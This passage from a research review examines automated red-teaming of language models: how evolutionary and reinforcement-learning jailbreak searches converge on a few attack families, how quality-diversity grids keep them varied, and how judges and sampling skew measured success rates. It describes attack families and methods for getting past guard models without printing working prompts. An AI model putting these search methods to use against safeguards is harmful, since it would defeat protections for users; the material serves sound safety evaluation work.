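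The judge remains a possible source of the advantage. A single classifier scored every attack, and no second judge or human checked its decisions. If it too readily counted replies written as fiction as harmful, it would have favoured hypothetical framing even when the replies were harmless.

Tava identifies the reward for success as the most likely cause of the narrowing, but does not test this by changing the reward. It also does not measure whether each update made particular attacks more likely. A run with random rewards would show how much narrowing the training method causes by itself.

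### Controls for an evolutionary search

Selection is easier to isolate in an evolutionary search because the rule that picks survivors is separate from the model that writes the variants. Each control below changes one part of an ordinary search and keeps the other settings and the number of queries the same. People or a model would label the attack families in every generation without knowing which version of the search produced them.

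The most direct control picks survivors at random. The search still scores every prompt, but the scores don't affect which prompts reproduce. With 100 prompts, 20 survivors and exact copying, drift alone would leave about two thirds of the initial variety after ten generations. If the population with random survivors loses more than that, the rewriting model is probably turning prompts into members of the same families. If the ordinary search loses more variety than the random version, the difference estimates the effect of selection. The model-compression search described earlier included a similar comparison, and its diversity barely fell under random sampling, but it varied numerical settings instead of rewriting text.

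Another control removes inheritance. The rewriting model always starts from the original seeds, and the software saves the best prompts from the whole run without using them as parents. If these prompts vary as little as the best ones from an ordinary search, inheritance is not needed to explain the narrowing, and the cause would lie in the seeds, the rewriting model, the judge or the target. If they vary more, inheritance is adding to the narrowing.

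The records from Tava's earlier runs suggest that a search without inheritance would still narrow somewhat. In the first three updates, when training had changed the attacker relatively little, the average distance between successful attacks was already 73% to 87% of the average distance between all attacks. Selecting the successful attacks once therefore narrows the set, even before any of them has influenced later attacks.

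If different attack families win when another model does the rewriting, the variation model's habits affect the outcome. A researcher can also check a model before the search by running chains of rewrites without selection, as Gurkan and colleagues did, but counting attack families instead of program skeletons. Starting the chains from several families would show whether they end in the same family or stay in different ones.

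A second judge can rescore the saved replies from a finished run, which takes little compute and shows whether the same family would have had the highest scores. But each generation depends on the scores in the one before, so only a new search with the second judge can show which families would have taken over. People also need to check some of the replies, because the two judges may make the same mistake.

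Starting the search from several seed sets, each with equal numbers from every known family, would show whether the same families dominate regardless of the starting population. Testing all the families against another target would help distinguish a weakness of the original target from an advantage that comes from the judge or the attack itself. An adapting defender can cause narrowing only if developers update the target during the search, so freezing the target removes that cause.

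A study comparing an ordinary search with one that picks survivors at random would need about 13 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 at the 5% significance level. This assumes that evolutionary searches vary as much as the four runs with an updating defender and the normal learning rate, where ADR had a standard deviation of 0.09 after 12 iterations. At 2,000 evaluations per run, the study would take 52,000 evaluations. Selection might narrow a population more with one rewriting model than with another, so a fuller study would run both versions with each model, which doubles the total.

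## Does a narrow search understate how vulnerable a model is?

A model can be vulnerable in three senses: at least one attack works, attacks break a large share of the tested behaviours within a budget, or many distinct attack families work. A narrow search can measure one of these correctly while giving badly wrong results for the others.

When some attack works against a model, convergence hides this only if the whole population settles on attacks that fail, as it did in early versions of ToxSearch.

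*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that a more lenient rule for combining attempts raises the attack success rate even when the attacks stay the same. If a behaviour counts as broken when any attempt on it succeeds, the effect of convergence depends on whether all behaviours share one population. If they do, the attack family with the best average score takes over, and behaviours that only other families can break appear safe. If each behaviour has its own population, different families can win in different populations, so each population can become uniform without lowering the success rate, provided that it converges on an attack that works.

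Convergence almost always lowers the number of attack families found. Counting only the families in the final population also misses any that worked earlier and then died out. Saved records of every success would recover those, but not the families the search never tried.

### An example with 100 behaviours

Suppose attack family A can break 60 of 100 behaviours, B can break 50 and C can break 20. Together they can break 80, while B and C without A can break 60. So 20 behaviours are vulnerable only to A, 40 are vulnerable to A and at least one other family, and 20 are vulnerable to B or C but not to A. None of the three families can break the remaining 20.

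If a single population serves all the behaviours and a prompt's fitness is the number of behaviours it breaks, selection favours family A. A search stuck on A gives a success rate of 60%, while the three families together would give 80%. A search that converged too early on family C would give only 20%.

Now suppose the developers train the model until A never works, and this training doesn't affect B and C. If the red team tests the model again with attacks from A, the success rate is 0%, but B and C still break 60 behaviours. The developers have seen 40 of these failures and believe they have fixed them, and the other 20 have never appeared in a test. The measured rate has dropped by 60 percentage points, while the true rate has dropped by only 20.

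A completely new search might find B. Once A scores zero, selection no longer favours it, and B can spread if the seeds or the rewriting model can produce it. A false 0% is most likely when the red team reuses its saved attacks or when the rewriting model keeps producing A.

If A breaks all 100 behaviours instead of 60, the search stuck on A gives the correct success rate of 100% but finds only one of the three families. After the fix, it gives 0%, although B and C can still break 60 behaviours. The measured rate then drops by 100 points and the true rate by 40.

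| | Search stuck on A | All three families |
|---|---|---|
| Does any attack work? | Yes | Yes |
| Success rate if A breaks 60 behaviours | 60% | 80% |
| Success rate if A breaks all 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Families that work | 1 | 3 |
| Success rate after a perfect fix for A | 0% | 60% |

### How much real attacks overlap

How much a narrow search understates the success rate depends on how many behaviours the other families break that the dominant one cannot. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured this for PAIR, an attack in which a language model revises a prompt over several rounds. They tested PAIR's three standard approaches (role play, logical argument and appeals to authority) on 100 behaviours from HarmBench. After three rounds against Mistral-7B, the approaches broke 53, 55 and 69 behaviours respectively, and 88 in total.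 Against Qwen3-0.6B, the best approach broke 75 and all three together broke 93.

Variety may not explain all of that gap. The combined figures use three times as many attempts, and the same attack can break different behaviours on a second run. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran the same genetic search three times against Vicuna-7B, with a separate population for each behaviour. The search broke about 74% of 100 behaviours, and its per-behaviour results had an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. These figures imply that two runs together would break about 81%, so repetition alone would add about seven points.

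Alotaibi and Ahmed's genetic search arranges sentences from a fixed pool of 30 around the harmful request. They also tested a second attack, in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites the whole prompt. Over three runs on 100 behaviours against the unprotected model, the genetic search succeeded in 222 of 300 cases, and the second attack succeeded in only six of the remaining 78.

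The result was very different when a guard model, a classifier that screens prompts and replies, protected the target. The genetic search succeeded in 3% of cases and the second attack in 19%. In 55 cases only the second attack succeeded, and in six only the genetic search did. At least one of the two succeeded in 21% of cases, about seven times the rate for the genetic search alone. The second attack did better with a smaller budget, using a median of 24 evaluations per behaviour, while the genetic search used 720.

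One kind of attack clearly understated the system's vulnerability here, but selection may not have been the cause. The genetic search could only rearrange its 30 sentences, and Alotaibi and Ahmed say it failed because the guard recognised the results as jailbreaks. A more varied population built from the same sentences might have failed too.

### What remains after a fix

In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that stopped most attacks in a test suite without making the system much safer. They tested two models that accept images, using 11 attacks that disguise a harmful request, for example as computer code or as text inside a picture. A behaviour counted as broken if any of the 11 attacks worked. Without a guard model, the attacks broke 89% of behaviours on one model and 94% on the other. With the best one, they still broke 66% and 82%.

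The researchers then added a step that restates the disguised request in plain language before the guard screens it. Success rates fell sharply for eight or nine of the 11 attacks. Yet the full suite still succeeded on 68% of behaviours on the first model and 70% on the second, mostly through two attacks that the new step handled badly. A red team that had used only one of the attacks that this step suppressed would have concluded that the defence worked.

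Training a model on a narrow set of attacks may leave a similar gap, which may be one reason AdvGRPO's defender improved least on jailbreaks collected from users. Training the target to refuse known attacks can also broaden the search. *Active Attacks* (2025) does this periodically with the attacks found so far. Those attacks stop earning rewards, which pushes the attacker towards parts of the search space it has barely explored.

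### Why a success rate is only a lower bound

If the judge is right, a search's success rate is a lower bound on the share of behaviours that some attack could elicit, because each success it counts is a behaviour the target really exhibited. Further searches can raise the combined rate but not lower it. The same holds for the number of families found. If the judge mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones, however, the measured rate can exceed the true one.

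A narrow search can greatly understate how vulnerable a model is. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their genetic search against Llama-2-7B without safeguards and broke 15 of 100 behaviours. They also ran it against the same model behind a safeguard that sends the model several altered copies of each prompt. The prompts from that second search broke 42 behaviours when sent to the unprotected model. Requiring prompts to work on altered copies as well apparently led the search to stronger attacks. The comparison comes from a single run, but it shows that a search can miss most of what the same algorithm is capable of finding.

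Such errors have a longer history in research on image classifiers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 published defences against small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. The developers of almost all of them had already tested attacks adapted to their own defence, but Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13 with better-adapted attacks. No single strategy would have been enough for every defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) automated part of this work by searching through combinations of known techniques. On ten of 24 defended models, the search found 3.0% to 50.8% more successful attacks than a standard set of four attacks, and on the other 14 it did about as well or slightly better.

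Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One of their methods was a genetic algorithm in which a language model rewrites the prompts, so population-based search can be very effective. But on a selected subset of the tests, this search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. The human figure combines the ideas of more than 500 people.

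These low rates had several causes, including fixed lists of old attacks, small budgets and methods designed for other defences. They show that a low success rate can badly understate how vulnerable a model is, but not how often premature convergence is the cause. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that testers can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

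A failed search is still some evidence of safety, and Kaur (2026) calculates how much in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful replies, the true rate of harmful replies to prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. In an adaptive search, however, each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. At the same confidence level, one failed trial only rules out success rates above 95%.

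Kaur also measures evidence by how differently a procedure performs on acceptable and unsafe models. Suppose that a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine, from (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9). If a narrower campaign would break 20% of unsafe models and the same 10% of acceptable ones, its failure lowers those odds by 11%.

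Kaur recommends estimating the first of these rates by testing the procedure on a model known to have the weakness. In the example with 100 behaviours, the model from before the fix would be a misleading choice. A search stuck on A would break it easily, but that would not show that the search could find B or C.

### Familiar and unfamiliar goals

A red team may also want to know whether its attacker can find kinds of harm it was not trained on. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA studied this in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to write attacks for any goal described in words. They took the goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, and kept some out of training.

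On familiar goals, the trained attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the same model before training. On unfamiliar goals, it succeeded 29.4% of the time after training and 20.9% before. The drop from 85% to 29.4% reflects a difference in judging as well as a failure to generalise, because a language model judged the familiar goals and garak's automatic detectors judged the unfamiliar ones. For some unfamiliar goals, the attacker's instructions also did not match what the detector checked for, and no attack succeeded.

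The researchers had chosen this attacker because it had the best record on familiar goals. Another version, trained against a different target, succeeded on 37.8% of attempts at unfamiliar goals, so the researchers' choice gave a lower estimate of how vulnerable the targets were to unfamiliar goals.

The team then added a diversity term to the reward to favour attacks that differed from a reference set written by the untrained model. In one setting, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on familiar goals but more often on unfamiliar ones, and its successful attacks were more varied than even the untrained model's. Without this term, it would have found fewer failures on the unfamiliar goals.

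But when Padmakumar and colleagues added the same diversity reward to the setup that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. They weighted the diversity and success rewards equally and lacked the compute to try other weights. Each result comes from a single run, so the benefit on unfamiliar goals needs replication.

### Sampling more replies

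A red team can also underestimate a model's vulnerability by testing each prompt only once. If a prompt has probability *p* of producing an unsafe reply, then *N* independent replies include at least one unsafe reply with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If the probability *p* of an unsafe reply is 1%, 64 replies will include at least one unsafe reply 47% of the time. Sampling only one reply therefore understates the model's vulnerability in both broad and narrow searches.

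Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, kept the prompts fixed and sampled more replies. Llama-2-7B gave at least one unsafe reply to 9% of 100 AdvBench requests when they sampled 16 replies per request, 18% with 64 and 73% with 1,024. If each reply had the same chance of being unsafe, whatever the request, a rate of 9% with 16 replies would imply 31% with 64 and almost 100% with 1,024. The slower rise suggests that some requests are much less likely than others to produce an unsafe reply.

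Generating 1,024 full replies per request takes a lot of compute, and most of them are similar refusals. The researchers so developed progressive diverse population sampling, which discards most replies before they are complete. The 16-reply version starts by generating the first 64 tokens of 1,024 replies. It keeps 256 replies and extends each by 64 tokens, then keeps 64 replies and extends each by 128 tokens, then keeps 16 replies and extends each by 256 tokens.

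At each cut, the software looks for the set *A* of replies with the highest value of

average quality of *A* + λ × average distance between pairs in *A*

Quality here means the text's probability under the target model, not how harmful the text is. Distance is computed from the model's internal representations, and λ sets the weight on diversity. Keeping a quarter of the population at each step is almost as strict as the truncation to a fifth analysed earlier. However, near-duplicates lower the score of the whole set, so they are less likely to survive together.

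Across four models and four benchmarks, this method obtained an unsafe reply for 83% of requests with 16 final replies, compared with 45% for ordinary sampling. With 64 final replies, the rates were 96% and 70%. The 64-reply version took 8% to 29% of the time needed to generate 1,024 full replies, and its success rate was within 3% of theirs or higher in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

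Training a model against the unsafe replies also made it safer. Before this training, 64 ordinary samples per request included at least one unsafe reply for 75% of requests. Training against unsafe replies found by ordinary sampling reduced this to 36%, and training against those found by the diverse method reduced it to 24%. Hajra and colleagues attribute the larger reduction to the diverse method's broader coverage of failures, but that method also tended to find more unsafe replies, so variety may not account for the whole difference.

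Sampling many replies to the same prompt does not replace searching for prompts. Qwen3-32B gave at least one unsafe reply to 56% of unmodified AdvBench requests when each was sampled 1,024 times. After a small change to the prompts, a single reply was unsafe for 64% of requests, and sampling 64 replies raised this to 99%.

A converged population does some of this repeated sampling by accident. If a prompt and its near-copies each work 5% of the time, 20 of them have a 64% chance of at least one success. But the judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and each request gets 64 harmless replies, it would flag at least one reply for 47% of requests. Sampling many replies can therefore overstate a model's vulnerability unless someone checks the successes.

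### When a narrow search finds more

A narrow search can reach the highest scores, as it did in Shelar and Desell's experiments, where the configuration with nearly all its grouped prompts in one species tied for the best median fitness. Spreading a fixed budget across several families can also lower the measured success rate. In the PAIR results against Mistral-7B, one round of each of the three approaches broke 48 behaviours in total, while three rounds of the best approach broke 69. A red team would not know the best approach in advance, but three rounds of a single approach still broke 59 on average. Against Qwen3-0.6B, one round of each broke 66 behaviours, three rounds of the best approach broke 75, and three rounds of a single approach broke about 67 on average. With so few rounds, refining one approach did at least as well on average as trying all three. Maple and colleagues did not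 test longer runs of a single approach, so it is unclear at what budget spreading starts to help.

The same can happen in the example with 100 behaviours. Suppose each family needs the whole budget to reach its full success rate, and breaks half as many behaviours with a third of the budget. If the overlaps shrink in proportion, a search that divides its budget equally among the three families breaks 40 behaviours, while a search that uses it all on A breaks 60. The true figure is 80, so the broad search understates the success rate more. But it finds all three families, and would show that B and C still work after a fix for A.

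Maple and colleagues recommend that red teams report the combined rate as well as the best attack's rate. The best attack's rate arguably shows what an attacker can actually do, but a real attacker can also switch to another approach when the first one fails.

A broad search may also miss attacks that take many queries to find. Suppose only one of ten families contains a working attack, and finding it takes 500 queries within that family. Dividing 2,000 queries equally gives each family 200, so the search always fails. Using all 2,000 on one randomly chosen family succeeds 10% of the time, and using 500 on each of four families succeeds 40% of the time. The best plan in this example is to search several families, but not all ten. In practice, a red team doesn't know how many queries an attack will need, and when early scores are all near zero, as they were for Deep and colleagues, the team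 can't easily tell which families to drop.

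## Which methods keep attacks diverse, and at what cost?

Several red-teaming methods, like *T-MAP*, sort attacks into a grid of categories chosen in advance, and each attack competes only with others in the same cell. The usual algorithm for this is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) presented in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* as a general search method. It suits problems such as robot design, where a user may want the fastest robot of every height and weight, not just the fastest overall.

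### One winner per cell

The user chooses a fitness function and a few features in which the candidates should differ. The software divides each feature into ranges or categories, and every combination of these is a cell. The search then runs as follows:

1. It creates some random candidates, works out the fitness and features of each, and puts each in the matching cell. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps only the fittest.
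2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the candidate there.
3. It works out the copy's fitness and features, which determine the copy's cell.
4. The copy enters that cell if the cell is empty or if the copy is fitter than the occupant, which the software then discards.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out. Fitness does not affect the choice of parents, and it affects survival only within a cell.

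In a grid with ten attack families along one side and ten topics along the other, the best family can hold at most the ten cells in its row, however high it scores. Under truncation to the top fifth, it would fill a population of 100 in three generations. In the grid, a weak early attack from another family survives until a better one is found for its cell.

MAP-Elites keeps only one candidate per cell, so selection within a cell is as strict as it can be. If two unrelated approaches both count as role play, only the higher-scoring one is kept. Mistakes by a noisy judge can also last longer than under truncation-and-copy, where the copies of a lucky prompt get new scores. MAP-Elites does not retest a cell's occupant, so a prompt that scored well by chance stays until another prompt beats its recorded score.

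The grid preserves variety only in the chosen features. If those were topic and prompt length, one attack family could fill every cell. The candidates can also all come to share one ancestor, because a candidate's descendants can take over cells far from its own. Mouret and Clune consider this spread an advantage. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did, because a good solution for one cell was sometimes a useful starting point for another.

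### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to attacks on language models. Its main grid crosses ten risk categories, such as fraud, with ten attack styles, such as role play, so the final archive holds up to 100 prompts.

Rainbow Teaming chooses the destination cell before it writes a new prompt, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak. A language model then rewrites a randomly chosen prompt from the archive to fit that cell's risk category and attack style. A judging model compares the target's reply to the new prompt with the saved reply to the cell's current prompt, and the cell keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply.

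Choosing the cell in advance keeps the rewriting model from skipping whole categories and avoids relying on a classifier that might mislabel prompts. But then nothing checks whether a rewritten prompt belongs in its cell. The categories also overlap, so nearly the same prompt can fit several of them. To limit these near-duplicates, Samvelyan and colleagues discard any rewrite whose wording is too close to its parent's, which removes about 24% of rewrites.

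When the search ran without this filter, the share of successful prompts in the archive rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike. Self-BLEU, which measures how much each prompt's wording overlaps with the others', rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Effective prompts had spread across cells, which the grid is meant to prevent. The filter reduced this spread but also lowered the success rate by seven percentage points. Since the filter compares wording, it may still let through prompts that use the same approach in different words.

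After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the archived prompts as successful against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% as successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four are small models from 2023 or 2024. The percentages are shares of the archive, so they are not comparable with success rates on a fixed list of behaviours.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with two reduced versions. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Both had lower success rates than the full method, so reusing prompts and moving them between cells both helped. The comparison did not include an ordinary evolutionary search without a grid, so it does not show how much diversity the grid preserved.

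Rainbow Teaming also compares its method with PAIR on 100 harmful behaviours, using the same model to write the attacks. According to the safety classifier Llama Guard, 66 of Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 prompts succeeded, covering 41 behaviours, while 14 of PAIR's 2,000 prompts succeeded, covering 11. A stricter classifier found successes on only seven behaviours for Rainbow Teaming and one for PAIR. Self-BLEU, which is lower when prompts are more varied, was 0.51 for Rainbow Teaming and 0.74 for PAIR. The number of final prompts does not show how many queries each search made along the way.

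### More prompts per cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes the limit of one prompt per cell, and argues that discarding all but the best prompt causes premature convergence within cells. It scores each prompt separately by the probability that a judging model calls the reply unsafe, and keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6.

They tested it against four 2024 models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with starting prompts from six datasets. Runs collected an average of 6,370 to 10,418 prompts, depending on the target, while Rainbow Teaming always ends with at most 100. To compare success rates, they took the highest-scoring prompt from each cell. With one of the datasets, 95.6% of these worked against Ministral 8B, compared with 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming.

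The larger collection is not necessarily more diverse. Dang and colleagues measured diversity as one minus self-BLEU. On three targets, both methods scored between 0.83 and 0.85. On Gemma 2 9B, RainbowPlus scored lower, at 0.79 against 0.85. These scores cover only the best prompt in each cell, because the calculation is slow for thousands of prompts, so they don't show whether the thousands of extra prompts include new approaches or are mostly rewordings.

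The baseline, Rainbow Teaming, was also much weaker in this comparison than in its original experiments. It succeeded with 36% to 47% of its prompts against Llama 3.1 8B, while Samvelyan and colleagues had reported about 92% against Llama 3 8B. Dang and colleagues used a rewriting model with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, and ran half as many iterations.

The choice of judge may also have raised RainbowPlus's measured success rate. It used one version of Llama Guard to score prompts during the search and a larger version to measure final success. When Samvelyan and colleagues used Llama Guard's score as the fitness in their own search, the success rate rose when measured with Llama Guard but fell when measured with GPT-4. They interpret this as the search exploiting the classifier.

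In a second test, on 400 HarmBench behaviours, RainbowPlus averaged an 81.1% success rate over 12 targets, compared with 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best earlier method. Almost all of that lead comes from Llama 2 7B, where the rates were 79.0% and 36.3%, and without that model it shrinks to about 0.3 points. For the ten targets that were open models from 2023, Dang and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers. On GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the two newer targets, RainbowPlus succeeded on 6.0% of behaviours and AutoDAN-Turbo on 20.5%.

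### Several specialised attackers

A grid can also guide the training of attacker models. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, train four attackers by reinforcement learning and give each one a share of the attack styles. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. At each step, an attacker receives a risk category *c* and a style *s* and writes an attack *x*, and the target gives a reply *y*. The reward is the average, over possible replies, of

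*p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) × *p*(*s* | *x*) × *r*(*x*, *y*)

where the first two terms are the probabilities that classifiers assign to the requested category and style, and *r* is the probability that the reply is unsafe. If an attack has a 0.9 probability of being unsafe and 0.9 of matching the category, but only 0.1 of matching the style, its reward is 0.08. An attacker therefore gains little by repeating a successful style when the instructions ask for another. Every 400 steps, the software reassigns the styles according to which ones each attacker produces most.

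The table shows the share of cells that each method filled. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning method that maximises success. GFlowNets train an attacker to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. Ruby Teaming adds a memory of successful attacks to Rainbow Teaming.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
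| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 82% | 54% |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning on examples labelled by cell | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The fine-tuning row shows the attacker before reinforcement learning, when it had learned only from example attacks labelled with their category and style. It already filled at least as many cells as GFlowNets did, so much of the gain in coverage seems to come from giving the attacker a target cell.

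A filled cell does not have to contain a successful attack. Wang and colleagues also add up the scores of all the archived prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the total was 102.2 for their method and 80.2 for GFlowNets, or about 0.69 and 0.70 per filled cell. Their average per cell was slightly lower than GFlowNets' on Gemma 2 9B and slightly higher on Qwen2.5 7B. The method's advantage is that it fills more cells with attacks of about the same strength.

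Wang and colleagues trained their attackers to fill the same grid they used for evaluation, whereas REINFORCE and GFlowNets were not trained to fill it. When a different model relabelled the styles, the method still had the highest total score on all three targets, so its lead is unlikely to depend on one classifier's quirks. However, the relabelling used the same list of styles, and Wang and colleagues leave tests with other lists to future work.

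The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is less fair because Rainbow Teaming started from raw benchmark prompts, which filled 11% to 13% of the grid. The trained attackers learned from a set that PAIR had already improved, which filled 32% to 37%.

### Evolving strategies instead of text

Mitra evolves a short description of each attack instead of its wording. The description consists of a main strategy, an optional second strategy, an encoding that disguises the text, and a persona. Software then builds the prompt from templates. A mutation that replaces the strategy always produces a different kind of attack, and a person can tell from the description what each successful attack does.

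The grid has six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length, for a total of 216 cells. With a population of 30 and up to 30 generations, a run makes at most about 900 evaluations. The search filled 36 cells, or 17%, and stopped filling new ones after about 20 generations. Hypothetical framing appeared in 31% of the filled cells and impersonating an authority in 9%.

In January 2026, Mitra tested attacks on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Devstral-small-2, a small coding model without dedicated safety training. The first three models were already about a year old or more. The best attacks scored 0.8 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and 1.0 on Devstral. On Claude, no attack scored above 0.4, the value for an ambiguous reply, so no cell was clearly better than another and the search had no basis for selection.

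These scores are a weak measure of harm. The judge only checked for refusal phrases, and it misclassified about 12% of 50 sampled replies. Every prompt also used the same generic request. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes a similar search that fixes both problems by using 400 HarmBench behaviours as requests and a language model as the judge. The search also replaces prompt length with harm category as the third feature.

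Mitra's design may not need an evolutionary search. Mouret and Clune note that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when a user can move through the feature space directly, because the user can test every cell. In Mitra's design, software sets the strategy and encoding directly, and there are only 36 combinations. 900 evaluations would be enough to test each one 25 times, with different personas and second strategies. This would also show which combinations fail, whereas the evolutionary search may never try some of them.

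### Families outside the grid

The main weakness of all these grids is that people choose the features beforehand, which Samvelyan et al. and Dang et al. both list as a limitation. Suppose ten attack families work against a target, and the designers' list of styles includes six of them. A search can fill every cell with a successful attack, for a reported coverage of 100%, and still miss the other four families.

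Some grids don't sort prompts by attack family. For tests on cyberattacks, Samvelyan and colleagues used a grid of ten stages of a cyberattack, such as reconnaissance, and ten ranges of prompt length. An automatic judge rated every prompt in the full archives as successful, and human experts agreed on 80% to 94% of them. But a single way of getting past the model's refusals could have filled all 100 cells.

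A full grid does not contain every working attack, even within the chosen categories. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 archives. On prompts from three other archives, which the same search had produced earlier, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the search again on the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%. The risk categories and styles were the same as before, so these cells contained many working attacks that were not in the 15 archives.

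*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that a 25-cell grid, used to attack models that grade reasoning, does not cover the space of possible texts. A worst-case guarantee would need three things that category labels such as "role play" do not provide: a measure of distance between complete attacks, a covering radius (the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest one in the archive), and a reason to think that attacks within that radius have similar effects.

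Some methods don't use a fixed grid. Shelar and Desell group prompts into species by their text, which requires no list of categories but does require a distance measure and a cutoff. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive whose cell boundaries change during the search. The user specifies only the number of cells, and each cell has a centre. If a new candidate is farther from every centre than the two closest centres are from each other, it replaces one of those two. The cells therefore spread out as the search finds new behaviour. Anne and colleagues tested this on simple games such as Pong, where a few numbers describe a player's behaviour. For attack prompts, someone would still have to choose which numbers describe an attack.

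### Rewarding variety directly

A method can also build variety into the attacker's training objective instead of reserving cells. GFlowNets do this by training the attacker to sample attacks in proportion to their reward. If one attack has a reward of 0.8 and another 0.4, the trained model should produce the first twice as often as the second, whereas a model that only maximises reward would settle on the first. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, GFlowNets filled 12 to 17 percentage points more of the grid than REINFORCE with the same number of evaluations, and had a higher total score on all three targets.

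Another option is to reward an attack for differing from earlier ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that an attacker trained only for success can keep exploiting a single reformulation. They keep a rolling dictionary of the strategies in past attacks and give the attacker a higher reward for a strategy that the dictionary does not already account for.

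He and colleagues used these attacks to train a defender. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time against it, with an average success rate of 2.9% on one model and 3.8% on the other. The defender also learned to check whether its next action served the user's task, so we can't tell from this result how much the varied attacks contributed.

A diversity reward can also make training collapse, as it did when Padmakumar and colleagues added one to their best general-purpose attacker. *Jailbreak-Zero* changes the training data instead of the reward.

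### The trade-offs in Jailbreak-Zero

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on the trade-offs of keeping attacks diverse. Its attacker, Gemma 3 27B, receives a safety policy, such as a definition of privacy violations, instead of a specific harmful request. The attacker writes thousands of prompts at once without improving on earlier ones. In the policy tests, the target was Llama 3.1 8B, and a prompt counted as successful only if all five sampled replies were unsafe.

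They report four measures:

- **Risk coverage** is the share of 14 policies for which more than 10% of the prompts succeed, not counting near-duplicates.
- **Average success** is the success rate averaged over the policies.
- **Semantic diversity** is the average number of topics among 1,000 successful prompts for a policy, found by clustering their embeddings.
- **Fidelity** compares how predictable real users' prompts and the attacks are to a language model trained on real prompts. A value of 0.5 means that, by a standard measure called perplexity, the attacks are twice as surprising as real prompts.

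The researchers then fine-tuned the attacker on pairs of prompts, one successful and one not, to make it more likely to write prompts like the successful one. To increase diversity, they cut the 5,000 pairs for each policy to 2,000 by repeatedly finding the two most similar successful prompts and dropping the pair that contained one of them. To increase fidelity, they added pairs in which both prompts succeeded but one looked more like a real user's.

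| Attacker | Policies covered (of 14) | Average success | Topics per policy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Fine-tuned on randomly chosen pairs | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Similar prompts removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Random pairs plus fidelity pairs | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Similar prompts removed, plus fidelity pairs | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

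Fine-tuning on random pairs more than doubled the success rate and slightly reduced the number of topics. Removing similar prompts then raised the number of topics by 90%, but lowered the success rate by 3.7 percentage points and the number of policies by one. A smaller change, starting from 3,000 pairs per policy instead of 5,000, raised the number of topics by 19% and lowered the success rate by only 1.3 points. Adding the fidelity pairs to the random ones lowered the success rate by 5.3 points and also reduced the number of topics.

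Increasing variety hurt performance more without fine-tuning. In one version, the attacker received a successful prompt and an instruction to choose another topic. The number of topics rose by 15%, but average success fell from 21.1% to 16.3%, and coverage fell by one policy.

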